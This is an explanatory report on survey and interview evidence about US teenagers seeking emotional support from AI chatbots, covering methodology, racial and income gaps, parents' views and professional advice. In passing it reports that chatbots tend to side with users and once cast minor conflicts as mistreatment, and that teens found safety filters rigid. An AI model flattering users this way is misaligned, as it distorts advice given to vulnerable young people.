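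The adult question also covers a shorter period because it uses the present tense. Pew's results for adults describe those who "ever use" chatbots for emotional support, while the teenagers said whether they had ever used one. An adult who sought support from a chatbot once in 2024 might not count herself among those who ever do.

### Recruitment

Pew, RAND and the 2026 census all used panels that recruit members at random. The Digital Wellness Lab used Alchemer, a survey company with a network of people who had agreed to be contacted about surveys. The Lab's survey therefore has no margin of error in the sense that Pew's does.

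The Lab's sample has some odd features. In it, 4.4% of American teenagers said they attended a private boarding school, though very few American teenagers do. Among the daily chatbot users, 46% agreed that they thought of their chatbot as a real person. That might be accurate for heavy users, or some respondents might have been agreeing with whatever statements they were shown. Bickham and colleagues used attention checks and removed gibberish and patterned answers. These steps catch the most careless respondents but cannot make a sample of volunteers representative.

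American participants in the Lab's survey gave their own consent, whereas Pew and RAND needed a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Leaving parents out could bring in teenagers whose parents would have refused, and it makes lying about age easier.

The 2025 companion survey mixed the two methods. eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports that 719 of the teenagers came from a panel recruited at random and 341, nearly a third of the sample, were volunteers from an opt-in panel.

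Volunteers do not explain the high figure in the 2026 census, however, because the survey didn't use any. SSRS, which ran the census, recruits its panel mainly from random postal addresses, as Ipsos does for Pew. It reached the young people through their parents. The margin of error was 3.8 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 38% and 12%.

### From RAND's 19% to Pew's 12%

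The results of Pew's survey and RAND's November survey differ by about seven percentage points, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each difference between the surveys contributed to that gap.

Age accounts for more than half of the gap between RAND's figure and Pew's. Removing those aged 18 to 21 lowers RAND's figure from 19.2% to about 16%. The remaining sample is still too old, because after weighting it has twice as many people aged 15 to 17 as aged 12 to 14, though the real groups are about the same size. Applying RAND's 10% rate for ages 12 to 14 to 13- and 14-year-olds, and its 18.5% rate for ages 15 to 17 to the rest of Pew's age range, gives about 15% for ages 13 to 17. The true equivalent may be a little higher, because 13- and 14-year-olds probably have a slightly higher rate than the 12-year-olds grouped with them.

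Chance alone could produce the remaining gap of about three points. RAND's figure for teenagers is based on 687 people. If weighting reduced its precision as much as it did Pew's, its margin of error is about 3.4 points, compared with 2.1 for Pew. The margin for the difference between two independent surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is about 4 points here.

Timing might add up to one percentage point to RAND's figure. RAND asked its question roughly six weeks after Pew did, and its overall figure had risen by an average of 0.7 points a month since early 2025, though some of that rise may not be real.

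The effect of the wording is harder to estimate. RAND named particular feelings, and a teenager who would not say she gets emotional support from a chatbot may well remember asking one something when she was stressed. RAND also gave My AI and Meta AI as examples of chatbots, which could have reminded some teenagers that they use one. Both differences would raise RAND's figure. But Pew's phrase "or advice" is not limited to particular feelings, so it could include requests that RAND's question excludes.

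| Difference | Likely share of the seven-point gap |
|---|---|
| Ages 12–21 instead of 13–17, and too few younger teenagers | About 4 points |
| Asking six weeks later | 0 to 1 point |
| Wording and examples | Unknown, probably 0 to 3 points |
| Base | None, since both are shares of everyone surveyed |
| Recruitment | Unknown, probably small |
| Chance | Enough to produce all of the remaining 3 points |

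The two surveys are therefore consistent, and together they suggest that between 12% and 15% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had turned to a chatbot for this sort of help in the autumn of 2025. The census figure of about 38% for the same ages is the outlier among the random-sample surveys, probably because many more teenagers say yes when asked about discussing personal problems than when asked about getting support.

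### Whether use is rising

RAND's press release *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that use for mental health advice had risen by more than 40% over the past year. The share rose from 13.1% to 19.2%, an increase of 47%, in less than a year. The November paper dates the earlier survey to 2024, but the paper that reported that survey dates it to February and March 2025, eight or nine months before November.

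The rise is larger than chance would normally produce. For two simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

The margin of error for the rise from 13.1% of 1,058 people to 19.2% of 1,009 is 3.2 points before adjusting for the design effect. A design effect of 1.65, the same as Pew's, raises it to 4.1 points. The early 2025 survey probably had a larger design effect, because only 147 respondents aged 18 to 21 represented 37% of the population. Even with a design effect of 2, the margin would be 4.5 points, still less than the 6.1-point rise.

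Some of the rise comes from a change in the ages of the sample. Those aged 12 to 14, who are least likely to use chatbots for emotional support, made up 30% of the weighted sample in early 2025 but 20% in November. With the earlier age mix, the November figure would have been about 18% and the rise about five points instead of six, which is still slightly more than the margin of error.

The margin also doesn't account for two other changes between the surveys. RAND reworded its question, replacing "generative AI" with "AI chatbots", adding Character.AI and Meta AI to the examples, and adding "stressed" to the feelings. McBain and colleagues acknowledge "slightly different wording". Adding "stressed" could matter because stress about exams and deadlines is common among students.

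The panels also differed. In early 2025 RAND combined its own American Life Panel with Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which Pew also uses. In November, according to the paper, RAND used only the American Life Panel. RAND's press release calls the November source the American Youth Panel, and Psychiatric Times (2025) uses that name in describing the earlier survey. The two names may well refer to the same young people, because RAND reaches minors through adult members of the American Life Panel. The November survey had no KnowledgePanel members under either name. If teenagers in KnowledgePanel are somewhat less likely to confide in chatbots, dropping them would have raised RAND's figure without any change in behaviour. That difference would also help explain why Pew's figure is lower.

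The answers about frequency are the best reason for caution about the increase from 13.1% to 19.2%. In early 2025, 65.5% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice did so at least monthly, which is 8.6% of everyone surveyed. In November, 42.8% did, or 8.2% of everyone surveyed. The share who regularly sought advice therefore did not rise, and the whole increase was among people who said they hardly ever did so. Broader question wording would produce this pattern by picking up marginal cases, but so would a real spread of the practice to people who try it once or twice.

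The share of teenagers who say they have ever used a chatbot for emotional support also tends to rise while the technology is new. A 14-year-old who asked ChatGPT for comfort in 2024 will still answer yes in 2026, even if she has not done it since, and some teenagers try it for the first time each month. The share can keep rising for years even if the number who seek support in any given month stays the same.

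Nearly all of RAND's increase was among teenagers. The rate for ages 18 to 21 went from 22.2% to 24.1%, a change well within sampling error. The rate for ages 12 to 17 rose from about 8% to 16%, or to about 14% after correcting the balance of ages. That rise of at least six points exceeds the margin of error of about four points. It is consistent with teenagers catching up with young adults, but a change of panel could also have affected this group most, because RAND reaches minors only through adults in their households.

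Pew appears to have asked teenagers about emotional support only once as of December 2026, so its data cannot show whether this use is changing. Its newer figures, including those in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), are for adults. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's summary, the October 2026 media census measured how many young people use AI in their free time, not how many seek support from it. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its AI census with new groups of young people, which may eventually show whether its 37% figure rises or falls.

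More teenagers have probably sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot by now than when Pew asked, because more of them use chatbots and anyone who has sought it even once still counts. RAND's surveys make a rise of a few percentage points plausible, but they do not show that more teenagers have come to depend on chatbots for emotional support or advice.

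## Which teenagers seek emotional support from chatbots, and why

McClain and colleagues report that 21% of Black teenagers told Pew they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic teenagers and 8% of White teenagers. The differences were smaller for casual conversation, which 22% of Black, 18% of Hispanic and 14% of White teenagers said they had used chatbots for. Boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates and generally for the same purposes.

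Pew's results do not explain the racial gap. Other surveys offer some clues, and in 2026 interviews, young people describe why they turn to a chatbot instead of a person.

### How firm the racial differences are

| Group | Teenagers surveyed | Use chatbots (%) | Emotional support or advice, all teenagers (%) | Emotional support or advice, chatbot users (%) | Casual conversation, all teenagers (%) |
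|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 279 | 69 | 21 | about 30 | 22 |
| Hispanic | 492 | 68 | 13 | about 19 | 18 |
| White | 536 | 58 | 8 | about 14 | 14 |

The percentages for chatbot users in each group come from dividing the share of the group who had sought support by the share who use chatbots. Pew did not publish these percentages.

The gap of 13 percentage points between Black and White teenagers is well outside sampling error. Pew's margins of 7.8 points for Black teenagers and 4.9 points for White teenagers apply, like its overall margin, to results near 50%. For a result p further from 50%, they shrink:

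margin at p = published margin × √(p × (1 − p)) ÷ 0.5

The margin of error is about 6.4 points for the 21%, 2.7 points for the 8%, and 7 points for the difference between them, so the true gap is probably between 6 and 20 points.

Comparing three groups on eight uses makes 24 comparisons. Even if the groups were identical, about one of these would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 95% level by chance. But chance would produce a gap this large relative to its margin of error in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

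The other differences in emotional support are less certain. The share of teenagers who seek it from chatbots is 8 points higher among Black teenagers than Hispanic teenagers, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points, and 5 points higher among Hispanic teenagers than White teenagers, with a margin of about 4.9. Because Pew rounds its percentages, either gap could actually be smaller than its margin of error. For casual conversation, McClain and colleagues report a difference only between Black and White teenagers.

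Black teenagers have a high rate of seeking emotional support or advice from chatbots, but because only about 14% of American children are Black, they probably make up about a quarter of the teenagers who have done so. White teenagers probably make up about a third. Nearly four in five Black teenagers had never sought this support or advice from a chatbot. Pew surveyed too few Asian teenagers to report on them separately.

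### What Pew did not publish

Pew says boys and girls use chatbots in similar ways, but it has not published separate figures for emotional support or advice. RAND's early 2025 survey found no statistically significant difference between the sexes. Pew also has not broken down the 12% by age, household income, mental health, loneliness or access to a therapist, so its results cannot show whether these are mostly teenagers in difficulty or a cross-section of those who use chatbots.

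Other research suggests that lonely and distressed teenagers are more likely to turn to chatbots for support. Hopelab cites a 2026 Common Sense Media survey in which young people who were lonely or found it hard to make friends were more likely to use AI for social and emotional support.

An experiment with 11- to 14-year-olds, *I am here for you* (2025), is consistent with this. The researchers used ChatGPT to write two conversations between a chatbot and a 12-year-old whose classmates had ignored the child's ideas in a group project. In one, the chatbot acted like a best friend, and in the other it was caring but made clear that it had no real feelings. The friend-like chatbot appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Liking a scripted conversation is different from confiding in a chatbot at home, but the result suggests that the teenagers who most need support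 may also be the most drawn to a chatbot that imitates a friend.

### Explanations for the gap between Black and White teenagers

Michelle Faverio, who co-wrote Pew's December 2025 report, found it hard to speculate about the reasons for racial differences in chatbot use, according to the TechCrunch article *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*. She was talking about chatbot use in general, more than two months before Pew published the figures on emotional support.

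**Higher use overall.** Black teenagers use chatbots more than White teenagers for almost everything, and fun is the only one of Pew's eight purposes with no statistically significant difference between racial groups. But if Black chatbot users sought emotional support at the same rate as White chatbot users, about 14%, then 9.5% of all Black teenagers would do so, not 21%. Higher chatbot use therefore explains only about 1.5 points of the 13-point gap between Black and White teenagers.

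Frequency of use explains more. Faverio and Sidoti found that 35% of Black teenagers, 33% of Hispanic teenagers and 22% of White teenagers use a chatbot every day. If seeking support rose in proportion to daily use, the 8% of White teenagers who seek support would correspond to 12% of Hispanic teenagers, close to the actual 13%, and to about 13% of Black teenagers, which leaves about 8 points unexplained.

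McClain and colleagues also found that 37% of Black teenagers were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with 26% of Hispanic and 23% of White teenagers. Confidence might make teenagers more willing to ask personal questions, or asking those questions might build their confidence. The choice of chatbot could matter too, since use of Character.ai varies by race in almost the same proportions as use of chatbots for emotional support.

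**Access to care.** A University of Pennsylvania expert interviewed for the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Chatbots and Youth Mental Health* describes young people's chatbot use as a story of "access, trust, and unmet need". In their paper on RAND's early 2025 survey, McBain and colleagues cite federal figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year and that 40% of those received no mental health care.

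Poor access to care may also lead people to chatbots. Hopelab reports that, in the Jed Foundation's research with Surgo Health, young people struggling with their mental health were most likely to turn to AI if they faced barriers to care. The research drew on surveys of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, according to WCBM's *Youth and AI*.

These barriers could explain the racial gap only if Black teenagers also faced far more of them than White teenagers do. BlackDoctor.pro's *Black Youth Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* suggests that clinicians ask Black patients about cost, transport, scheduling and stigma. These questions are sensible, but they are not evidence of how many patients face such barriers. Word In Black (2026) reports that suicide rates among Black people have risen sharply over the last two decades, which points to growing need but does not in itself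 show a lack of care.

*Black Teens Lead In AI Use For Schoolwork, Pew Survey Shows* (Buyinza, 2026) includes a similar argument about homework. José Luis Vilson, who runs an education nonprofit, told Buyinza that Black students may rely on chatbots because they get less tutoring and mentoring. The same could be true of emotional support, but nobody has yet tested this with Pew's data.

**Trust.** Some Black participants in Hopelab's interviews said they found it easier to confide in a chatbot than in the people around them. One young woman asked ChatGPT about microaggressions, small slights about her race, because her best friend was White and would not have understood. Another said she was generally sceptical of others and felt safe telling a chatbot anything. These accounts make distrust a plausible explanation, but a few interviews cannot show that it is more common among Black teenagers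 than White ones.

RAND's findings do not fit any of these explanations well. McBain and colleagues found no statistically significant racial difference in the use of AI for mental health advice, but their sample had only 103 Black respondents. By a rough calculation, a survey of that size would miss a gap as large as Pew's about one time in three. Black respondents were also much less likely than White respondents to find the advice helpful (odds 0.15 times as high, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.65), though that estimate probably rests on little more than a dozen Black users. If it is even roughly right, especially helpful advice does not explain why Black teenagers use chatbots.

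### The reasons young people give

The most detailed account of young people's reasons comes from Hopelab, a youth mental health nonprofit, and the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard. In spring 2026 they spoke to 30 people aged 14 to 22, deliberately recruiting many LGBTQ+ participants and young people of colour. Nineteen were high school students in four focus groups, organised with help from In Tandem, which connects young people with institutions. The researchers interviewed the other 11 individually through Dscout, a research platform. All 11 had said they used AI for social and emotional support.

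*Young People's AI Use for Social and Emotional Purposes* (Figueroa, Lara Lombarde and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and focus groups with 48 people of the same ages, from diverse backgrounds across the United States. Caroline Figueroa did this research with collaborators at Stanford and Hopelab, so the two studies are not fully independent. Neither can show how common each reason is.

Young people repeatedly cite chatbots' availability as a reason for using them. One young woman told Hopelab that during a hard time she did not want to wait two or three days for a friend to call or text back. Another asked a chatbot at four in the morning how to manage stress. It suggested a grounding exercise in which a person names things they can see, touch, hear, smell and taste.

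In a Health Affairs (2026) podcast, Figueroa said that chatbots are free and have no waiting list, while only about half of teenagers who need mental health help get it. One teenager she interviewed came from a culture that stigmatises seeking such help, a barrier that lower costs and shorter waiting lists would not remove.

In these accounts, young people valued chatbots for both privacy and freedom from judgement. A Black teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because she felt no judgement from it. Others liked the idea that a chatbot could not gossip or use a secret against them. One nonbinary young adult believed that users could delete a ChatGPT log, but the company may still keep a copy after a user deletes a conversation.

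The wish for secrecy can be stronger when the subject is more serious. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, an interview study of adolescents who self-injure, added AI as a topic after about a third of the participants had enrolled, because adolescents were raising it themselves. The adolescents used AI to get feedback and explore their emotions, and often sounded embarrassed or ambivalent about using it. They complained of generic answers and rigid safety filters, and some were concerned about confidentiality.

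Some young people told Hopelab that they did not want to burden their friends. "You don't want to trauma dump all over your friends," one said. Another had been talking to a friend about problems with a partner. Then the friend went through a break-up and could not bear to hear about anyone else's relationship, so the participant turned to a chatbot out of respect for the friend.

Many also thought the chatbot's advice was better. An Asian teenage boy was nervous before a soccer game in which his team's best player was injured. His father's advice to focus on the game did not help, but a chatbot gave him specific steps for calming down. A Black teenage girl described her parents' advice as a "quick Band-Aid" and wanted to go into more depth. A young adult estranged from their family asked the chatbot for advice because they had no adult to ask. Others asked it for a neutral opinion on whether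 they were in the wrong, although several knew that it tended to take their side.

Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* lists the reasons teenagers gave Common Sense Media in 2025 for using AI companions. Entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%) were the most common, while 18% cited advice, 17% availability, 14% the absence of judgement and 9% that it was easier than talking to real people. Many of these teenagers were not looking for comfort, and the emotional reasons would presumably rank higher among those who were.

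### What they ask

Teenagers often ask chatbots for ordinary kinds of help. Figueroa writes that they ask about anxiety, how to settle family conflicts and what a classmate's text means. Some ask a chatbot to explain a friend's or parent's point of view, which can stop an argument from escalating. A 15-year-old boy who had been asking ChatGPT about health symptoms said that without it he would probably have asked his mother, whom he used to ask about everything.

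*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed messages that 3,363 young people typed into AI apps between January and September 2025, just before Pew's survey. Unlike interviews, this method does not depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Aura, a parental monitoring app on their phones or tablets, recorded the messages through its keyboard. A language model sorted the messages by theme, and the researchers checked its work against a sample that people had coded.

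The researchers found that 12.4% of users had sought support at least once for feelings such as sadness, anxiety or loneliness, 8.2% for anger or frustration, and 15.4% for help with a real social situation. These groups overlap. To protect privacy, the researchers published invented examples modelled on real messages, including a child worried about making new friends and another who wanted to practise telling their parents about a grade.

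The 12.4% is lower than Pew's 18% of chatbot users, which is unsurprising because the study's sample included younger children, whose parents had paid to monitor them, and the study left out chatbots inside apps such as Snapchat. Children who know that a parent is watching may also avoid telling a chatbot about their troubles.

Maheux and colleagues also measured how often users sought support. They counted "app-days", each covering everything one user typed into one app on one day. Users sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness on only 3% of app-days. The 417 users who sought it did so on 1,292 app-days, an average of about three each over up to nine months. A few users probably account for many of those days, and the keyboard would have missed some conversations. Even so, most of these young people seem to have confided in a chatbot only occasionally.

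### What worries them

Many of the young people who use chatbots for support are uneasy about it. Figueroa describes the research with 48 young people, in which participants named dependence as one of the main risks. One Black teenage girl did not want to become emotionally attached because she would be left without support "if the servers shut down". An Asian teenage girl felt that her reliance on AI was already unhealthy and was trying to go back to the people around her. A young Black woman thought she might be more comfortable talking about her feelings if she could not "hide behind a robot".

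They also worry about how chatbots affect their relationships with other people. A participant in Hopelab's study became irritated when friends did not reply as quickly as a chatbot. Another wondered why anyone used to constant agreement would talk to a person who might disagree. One of Figueroa's interviewees found that when they described minor conflicts, the chatbot jumped to the conclusion that the other person was mistreating them. Some also feared that their private messages could leak or that companies would misuse them. Few of these concerns led to calls for a ban, and one 16-year-old boy pointed out that a ban would also remove the benefits.

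Few teenagers raised these worries. In Pew's survey, 354 teenagers expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and Pew asked them for their main reason. Of these, 34% mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity, and 25% mentioned jobs. Just 2% said AI would hurt relationships, and 1% (about four people) said it would be bad for mental health.

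Pew asked teenagers for the main reason behind their view of how AI as a whole will affect society, so their answers do not show how much emotional risk they see in chatbots. A girl who worried about her own attachment to a chatbot could still have thought first of jobs. Figueroa and Hopelab, by contrast, asked directly about emotional support, and many of their participants had used chatbots for it. The 34% does not measure fear of emotional dependence either, because Pew's category combines overreliance with lost thinking skills.

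Some survey evidence supports the interviewees' concern about dependence. Hopelab cites the Rithm Project's finding that nearly half of teenagers who use AI for emotional support turn to it more often than to the people in their lives. That share may not hold for Pew's 12%, which includes teenagers who tried it only once.

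## What parents know and what they would allow

Before each teenager took Pew's survey, one of their parents answered a shorter set of questions. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of parents said their teenager uses AI chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they use them. Most parents were comfortable with their teenager using chatbots for searching, schoolwork and fun, but 58% were not OK with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one.

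### The gap between parents and teenagers

Pew asked parents whether, as far as they knew, their teenager ever uses a chatbot. Of the parents surveyed, 51% said yes, 18% said no and 28% were not sure. Pew did not ask the remaining 4%, who had never heard of chatbots.

CBS News called the 13-point difference a "perception gap", and its headline said that many parents aren't aware of their teenagers' use. That is fair, but it doesn't mean that 13% of parents have been deceived, because parents who answered "not sure" weren't wrong. Among parents who gave a definite answer, 74% said yes, compared with 64% of teenagers.

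The two totals could differ by 13 points even if no parent was mistaken. If every parent who said yes or no was right, the additional 13% of teenagers who use chatbots would all have parents who were unsure or had never heard of chatbots. Those parents make up about 32% of all parents, so roughly four in ten of their children would be using chatbots, which is quite plausible.

The real number of mistaken parents could also be higher than the gap suggests, because Pew compared the total for parents with the total for teenagers, and errors in opposite directions cancel out:

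gap = share of teenagers who use chatbots but whose parent did not say so − share who do not use them but whose parent said they did

If 5% of parents said their teenager uses chatbots when the teenager said they don't, then 18% of teenagers would be using chatbots and have a parent who did not say so. This calculation is approximate because Pew weighted the two groups separately. Pew surveyed parents and teenagers in pairs, so it could count how many parents gave the same answer as their own child, but it has not published that result.

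Chance does not explain the gap, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 points even if the parents and teenagers were unrelated samples. But a parent who wrongly said no was not necessarily deceived. Their teenager may, for example, never have thought to mention using Copilot on a school laptop.

### Who has talked about it

Asked whether they ever talk with their teenager about using chatbots, 54% of parents said yes and 42% said no. Pew did not ask what they talked about, so a warning about cheating on an essay counts the same as a long conversation about loneliness.

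In Common Sense Media's 2026 AI census, more than four in ten children aged 9 to 17 said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. That share is close to Pew's 42%, but partly by coincidence, since the census included younger children and asked about a narrower subject.

Higher-income parents were more likely to say that their teenager uses chatbots and that they had talked with their teenager about them. In households earning $75,000 or more, 54% of parents said their teenager uses chatbots, compared with 42% in households earning less than $30,000. The shares who had talked about chatbots with their teenager were 56% and 43%. Yet McClain and colleagues also found that 20% of teenagers in the poorest households do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in the richest. Some lower-income parents may therefore report less use because they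 know less about it, not because their teenagers use chatbots less.

### What parents would accept

Pew asked parents whether they would be OK with their teenager using a chatbot for each of the eight purposes on the teenagers' list.

| Purpose | OK (%) | Not OK (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 79 | 6 | 11 |
| Fun or entertainment | 69 | 11 | 16 |
| Create or edit images or videos | 66 | 14 | 15 |
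| Summarize an article, book or video | 64 | 19 | 13 |
| Get help with schoolwork | 58 | 23 | 15 |
| Get news | 50 | 24 | 21 |
| Casual conversation | 28 | 45 | 23 |
| Get emotional support or advice | 18 | 58 | 20 |

These are percentages of all parents, including the 4% who were not asked the question because they had not heard of chatbots. Excluding those parents changes the last row only slightly, to 19%, 60% and 21%.

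Emotional support or advice is the only use that a majority of parents reject, and the margin of error of 3.3 points is too small to put that majority in doubt. Casual conversation comes next, with more parents rejecting it (45%) than accepting it and nearly a quarter undecided. Fathers were more likely than mothers to be OK with casual conversation (33% versus 24%), but 18% of each were OK with emotional support or advice.

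Parents seem to object more to teenagers using chatbots for personal matters than to chatbots themselves. Far fewer are troubled by teenagers using them for schoolwork, even though a chatbot can do a teenager's thinking for them.

A later survey, described in Powell's *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (2026), asked parents about AI-led therapy, a more clinical use. Rosemary Martoma, a paediatrics instructor at Harvard Medical School, led the study, which surveyed 572 parents of children aged 5 to 17 in November 2025. Of these parents, 76% were "not too comfortable" or "not comfortable at all" with AI-led therapy for their child, and about 24% were somewhat or very comfortable.

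Martoma's survey found 76% of parents opposed, compared with 58% in Pew's, but a fifth of Pew's parents said they were not sure, while the two groups in Martoma's survey account for everyone. Among Pew's parents who took a side, 76% were also opposed, so both surveys found about three opponents for every supporter. The exact match is a coincidence, because Martoma's survey asked about therapy, which is a bigger step than support or advice, and included parents of much younger children.

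Martoma's survey also found that parents were most concerned about accurate diagnosis, the chatbot's empathy, a medical professional's recommendation and privacy. Cost, flexible scheduling and waiting times mattered less to them. Parents were more comfortable with AI-led therapy for their child if they would accept it for themselves, or if their child had received behavioural therapy in the past year. Everyday use of chatbots by parents or children made no difference, so parents may not drop their objections just because the technology becomes familiar.

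### Differences between groups of parents

Some groups were noticeably more willing to accept emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Each margin of error below is Pew's published figure for the group, scaled to these lower percentages.

| Parents | Number surveyed | OK with emotional support or advice (%) | Approximate margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 300 | 30 | 6.6 |
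| $30,000 to $74,999 | 431 | 16 | 4.4 |
| $75,000 or more | 727 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Black | 295 | 27 | 6.7 |
| Hispanic | 467 | 18 | 4.8 |
| White | 587 | 17 | 3.5 |

The income difference is fairly reliable. Parents in the poorest households are 14 points above those in the middle income band and 12 points above those in the top band. The margins of error on these differences are about 8 and 7 points, respectively. The difference between the middle and top bands could be due to chance.

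The racial differences are closer to their margins of error. Black parents are 10 points above White parents, with a margin of about 7.6, and 9 points above Hispanic parents, with a margin of about 8.3. McClain and colleagues, who had the unrounded figures, report both differences as real, but the true gaps could be very small.

Lower-income parents are more accepting than higher-income parents of chatbots for emotional support, but less accepting of some other uses. Among parents earning under $30,000, 67% would be OK with their teenager searching for information with a chatbot, compared with 83% of those earning $75,000 or more. The gap is similar for using one for fun. The cost of therapy may be one reason lower-income parents are more accepting of emotional support, but Pew did not ask parents to explain their answers, and the parents in Martoma's survey ranked cost below accuracy and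 privacy. Pew also has not published results for income and race together, so the differences by income may partly reflect differences by race, or the reverse.

Black teenagers were also the most likely to have sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, at 21%. Their parents' greater acceptance may make this easier, or parents may have become more accepting after seeing their children use chatbots this way.

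### What Pew did not ask parents

Pew asked parents what they would be OK with, but its published questions don't include whether their own teenager seeks emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The 51% of parents who know that their teenager uses chatbots may be thinking only of homework. The survey therefore cannot show how many parents are unaware of this use. RAND's finding that most young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots tell no one suggests that many are.

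The totals also don't show how many teenagers are going against their parents' wishes. Among parents, 18% would accept this use, and 12% of teenagers have tried it, so those teenagers could all have a parent who approves or all have one who objects. Pew could find out by matching each teenager's answer with their own parent's.

Parents who are "not OK" with something also haven't necessarily forbidden it. Some of the 58% will have set a rule, but others may never have thought about the question until Pew asked.

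### What professional bodies advise

Guidance for parents is broadly consistent on how to talk to teenagers about chatbots, but differs on whether to let them use chatbots for emotional support at all.

In advice issued with Brainstorm, a Stanford University laboratory, on 20 November 2025, Common Sense Media told parents not to let teenagers use chatbots for mental health or emotional support. Klein (2025) reports in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that the recommendation followed four months of testing popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

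The American Psychological Association took a softer line that same month. Its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) warns against using chatbots in place of a qualified professional, but does not tell parents to ban emotional use. It recommends that parents learn about the products, discuss their benefits and risks openly, and explain that chatbots predict text and were not built to provide mental health care. It also advises parents to watch for changes in sleep or activities, social withdrawal and mentions of an AI friend, and to offer other sources of help where they can. Caroline Figueroa and Amber Childs, who have both commented publicly on teenagers' chatbot use, sat on the expert panel.

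Paediatricians and child psychiatrists then published differing advice. In June 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics, in *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots*, told doctors that an "avoid all chatbots" message is "likely not realistic" and not the most helpful one for most families. It suggests that parents ask a teenager to show them how a chatbot works and explain how using it feels, and that families choose the most protective privacy settings. The academy's page for parents, *How do teens use AI?*, recommends that families agree on rules, including what to do if a chatbot replies with something frightening.

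A month later, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry published a fact sheet, *AI Chatbots: What Parents Should Know*, which calls AI companions unsafe for children. The academy urges parents to seriously consider limiting or removing access and to monitor what their child does online, more closely if the child is a teenager with depression or another mental health problem.

The two groups' advice conflicts partly because it covers different products. The psychiatrists warn about companions, while the paediatricians were explaining why families cannot avoid chatbots altogether, now that they are built into search engines and games. A parent could follow both by blocking Replika and allowing ChatGPT, but would still have to decide what to do about a daughter who confides in ChatGPT. The psychiatrists define companions loosely enough that her use might count as companion use.

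Common Sense Media's rule clearly applies to teenagers, but it is hard to enforce. A parent can block an app, but to prevent one kind of conversation within it, the parent has to know what the teenager types. More than a quarter of parents are not sure whether their teenager uses chatbots. Even parental controls still require the teenager's cooperation.

Monitoring can also do harm. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that a chatbot may be the "only private or psychologically safe outlet" for some young people, such as those who have no trusted adult or live in an unsafe home. For them, a parent reading their messages could be worse than no supervision. The association also lists hiding chatbot use as a sign of over-reliance, but a teenager whose parent has banned chatbots has reason to hide even occasional use.

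The advice to ask questions without judgement is common to most of the guidance and easier to follow. "Parents don't need to be AI experts", Jason Nagata, a paediatrician, told the reporter for OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025); they need to be curious about their children's lives. Jonathan Cantor, who worked on RAND's survey, likewise urges adults to start these conversations in TechTarget's *More kids use AI chatbots for mental health. What's the doc's role?*

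### Whether the advice works

None of these organisations cites a trial of its advice to parents. Common Sense Media tested chatbots, and poor answers from a chatbot are a good reason for caution, but such tests cannot show what a teenager does after a parent bans chatbots. The teenager might turn to a friend or a counsellor, keep using chatbots in secret, or talk to nobody.

The American Psychological Association calls for randomised trials and long-term studies of chatbots' effects on mental health, but not of what parents say about them. Warning signs such as poor sleep and social withdrawal are common in distressed teenagers whether or not they use a chatbot, so they are good reasons to check on a child but weak evidence that a chatbot is responsible.

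To test the advice, researchers would have to randomly assign families to hold guided conversations, restrict access or carry on as usual, then track the teenagers' wellbeing and willingness to seek help. Guidance for parents is still developing. Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026) wrote in August, in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, that they had published safety guidelines for clinicians and were now working to help parents. For now, an open conversation is the easiest recommendation to defend, because it takes little effort and parents can start one without already knowing what their teenager is doing.

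## Character.AI and role-playing chatbots

Child psychiatrists warn parents most strongly about companion chatbots, and Character.AI is one of the most widely used. It is a role-playing service where people talk with fictional, historical or invented characters, mostly created by other users. On 4 April 2026 the New York Times reported that one in eleven teenagers surveyed by Pew had used Character.AI. The Star republished the story as *What teens are doing with those role-playing chatbots*.

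### Where "one in eleven" comes from

The fraction the Times printed is the 9% that Faverio and Sidoti published in December 2025. Pew collected it in autumn 2025 from the same group of teenagers, 12% of whom reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. The figure was six months old when the Times printed it, and Character.AI had since closed its open-ended chats to minors.

Pew asked the 894 teenagers who use chatbots which of six named products they ever use. Of these, 14% said they use Character.AI, which is 9% of all teenagers (Pew Research Center, 2025). The margin of error on the 9%, calculated in the same way as for the 12%, is about two points, so the true share was probably between 7% and 11%. Nine percent would be about 1.9 million teenagers.

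| Chatbot | All teenagers (%) | Teenagers who use chatbots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59 | 92 |
| Gemini | 23 | 36 |
| Meta AI | 20 | 31 |
| Copilot | 14 | 23 |
| Character.AI | 9 | 14 |
| Claude | 3 | 5 |

The 9% covers teenagers who use Character.AI for any purpose, including writing a story or role-playing with a cartoon villain, so it doesn't measure how many have a chatbot friend. There is also no reason to assume that all of these teenagers are among the 12%.

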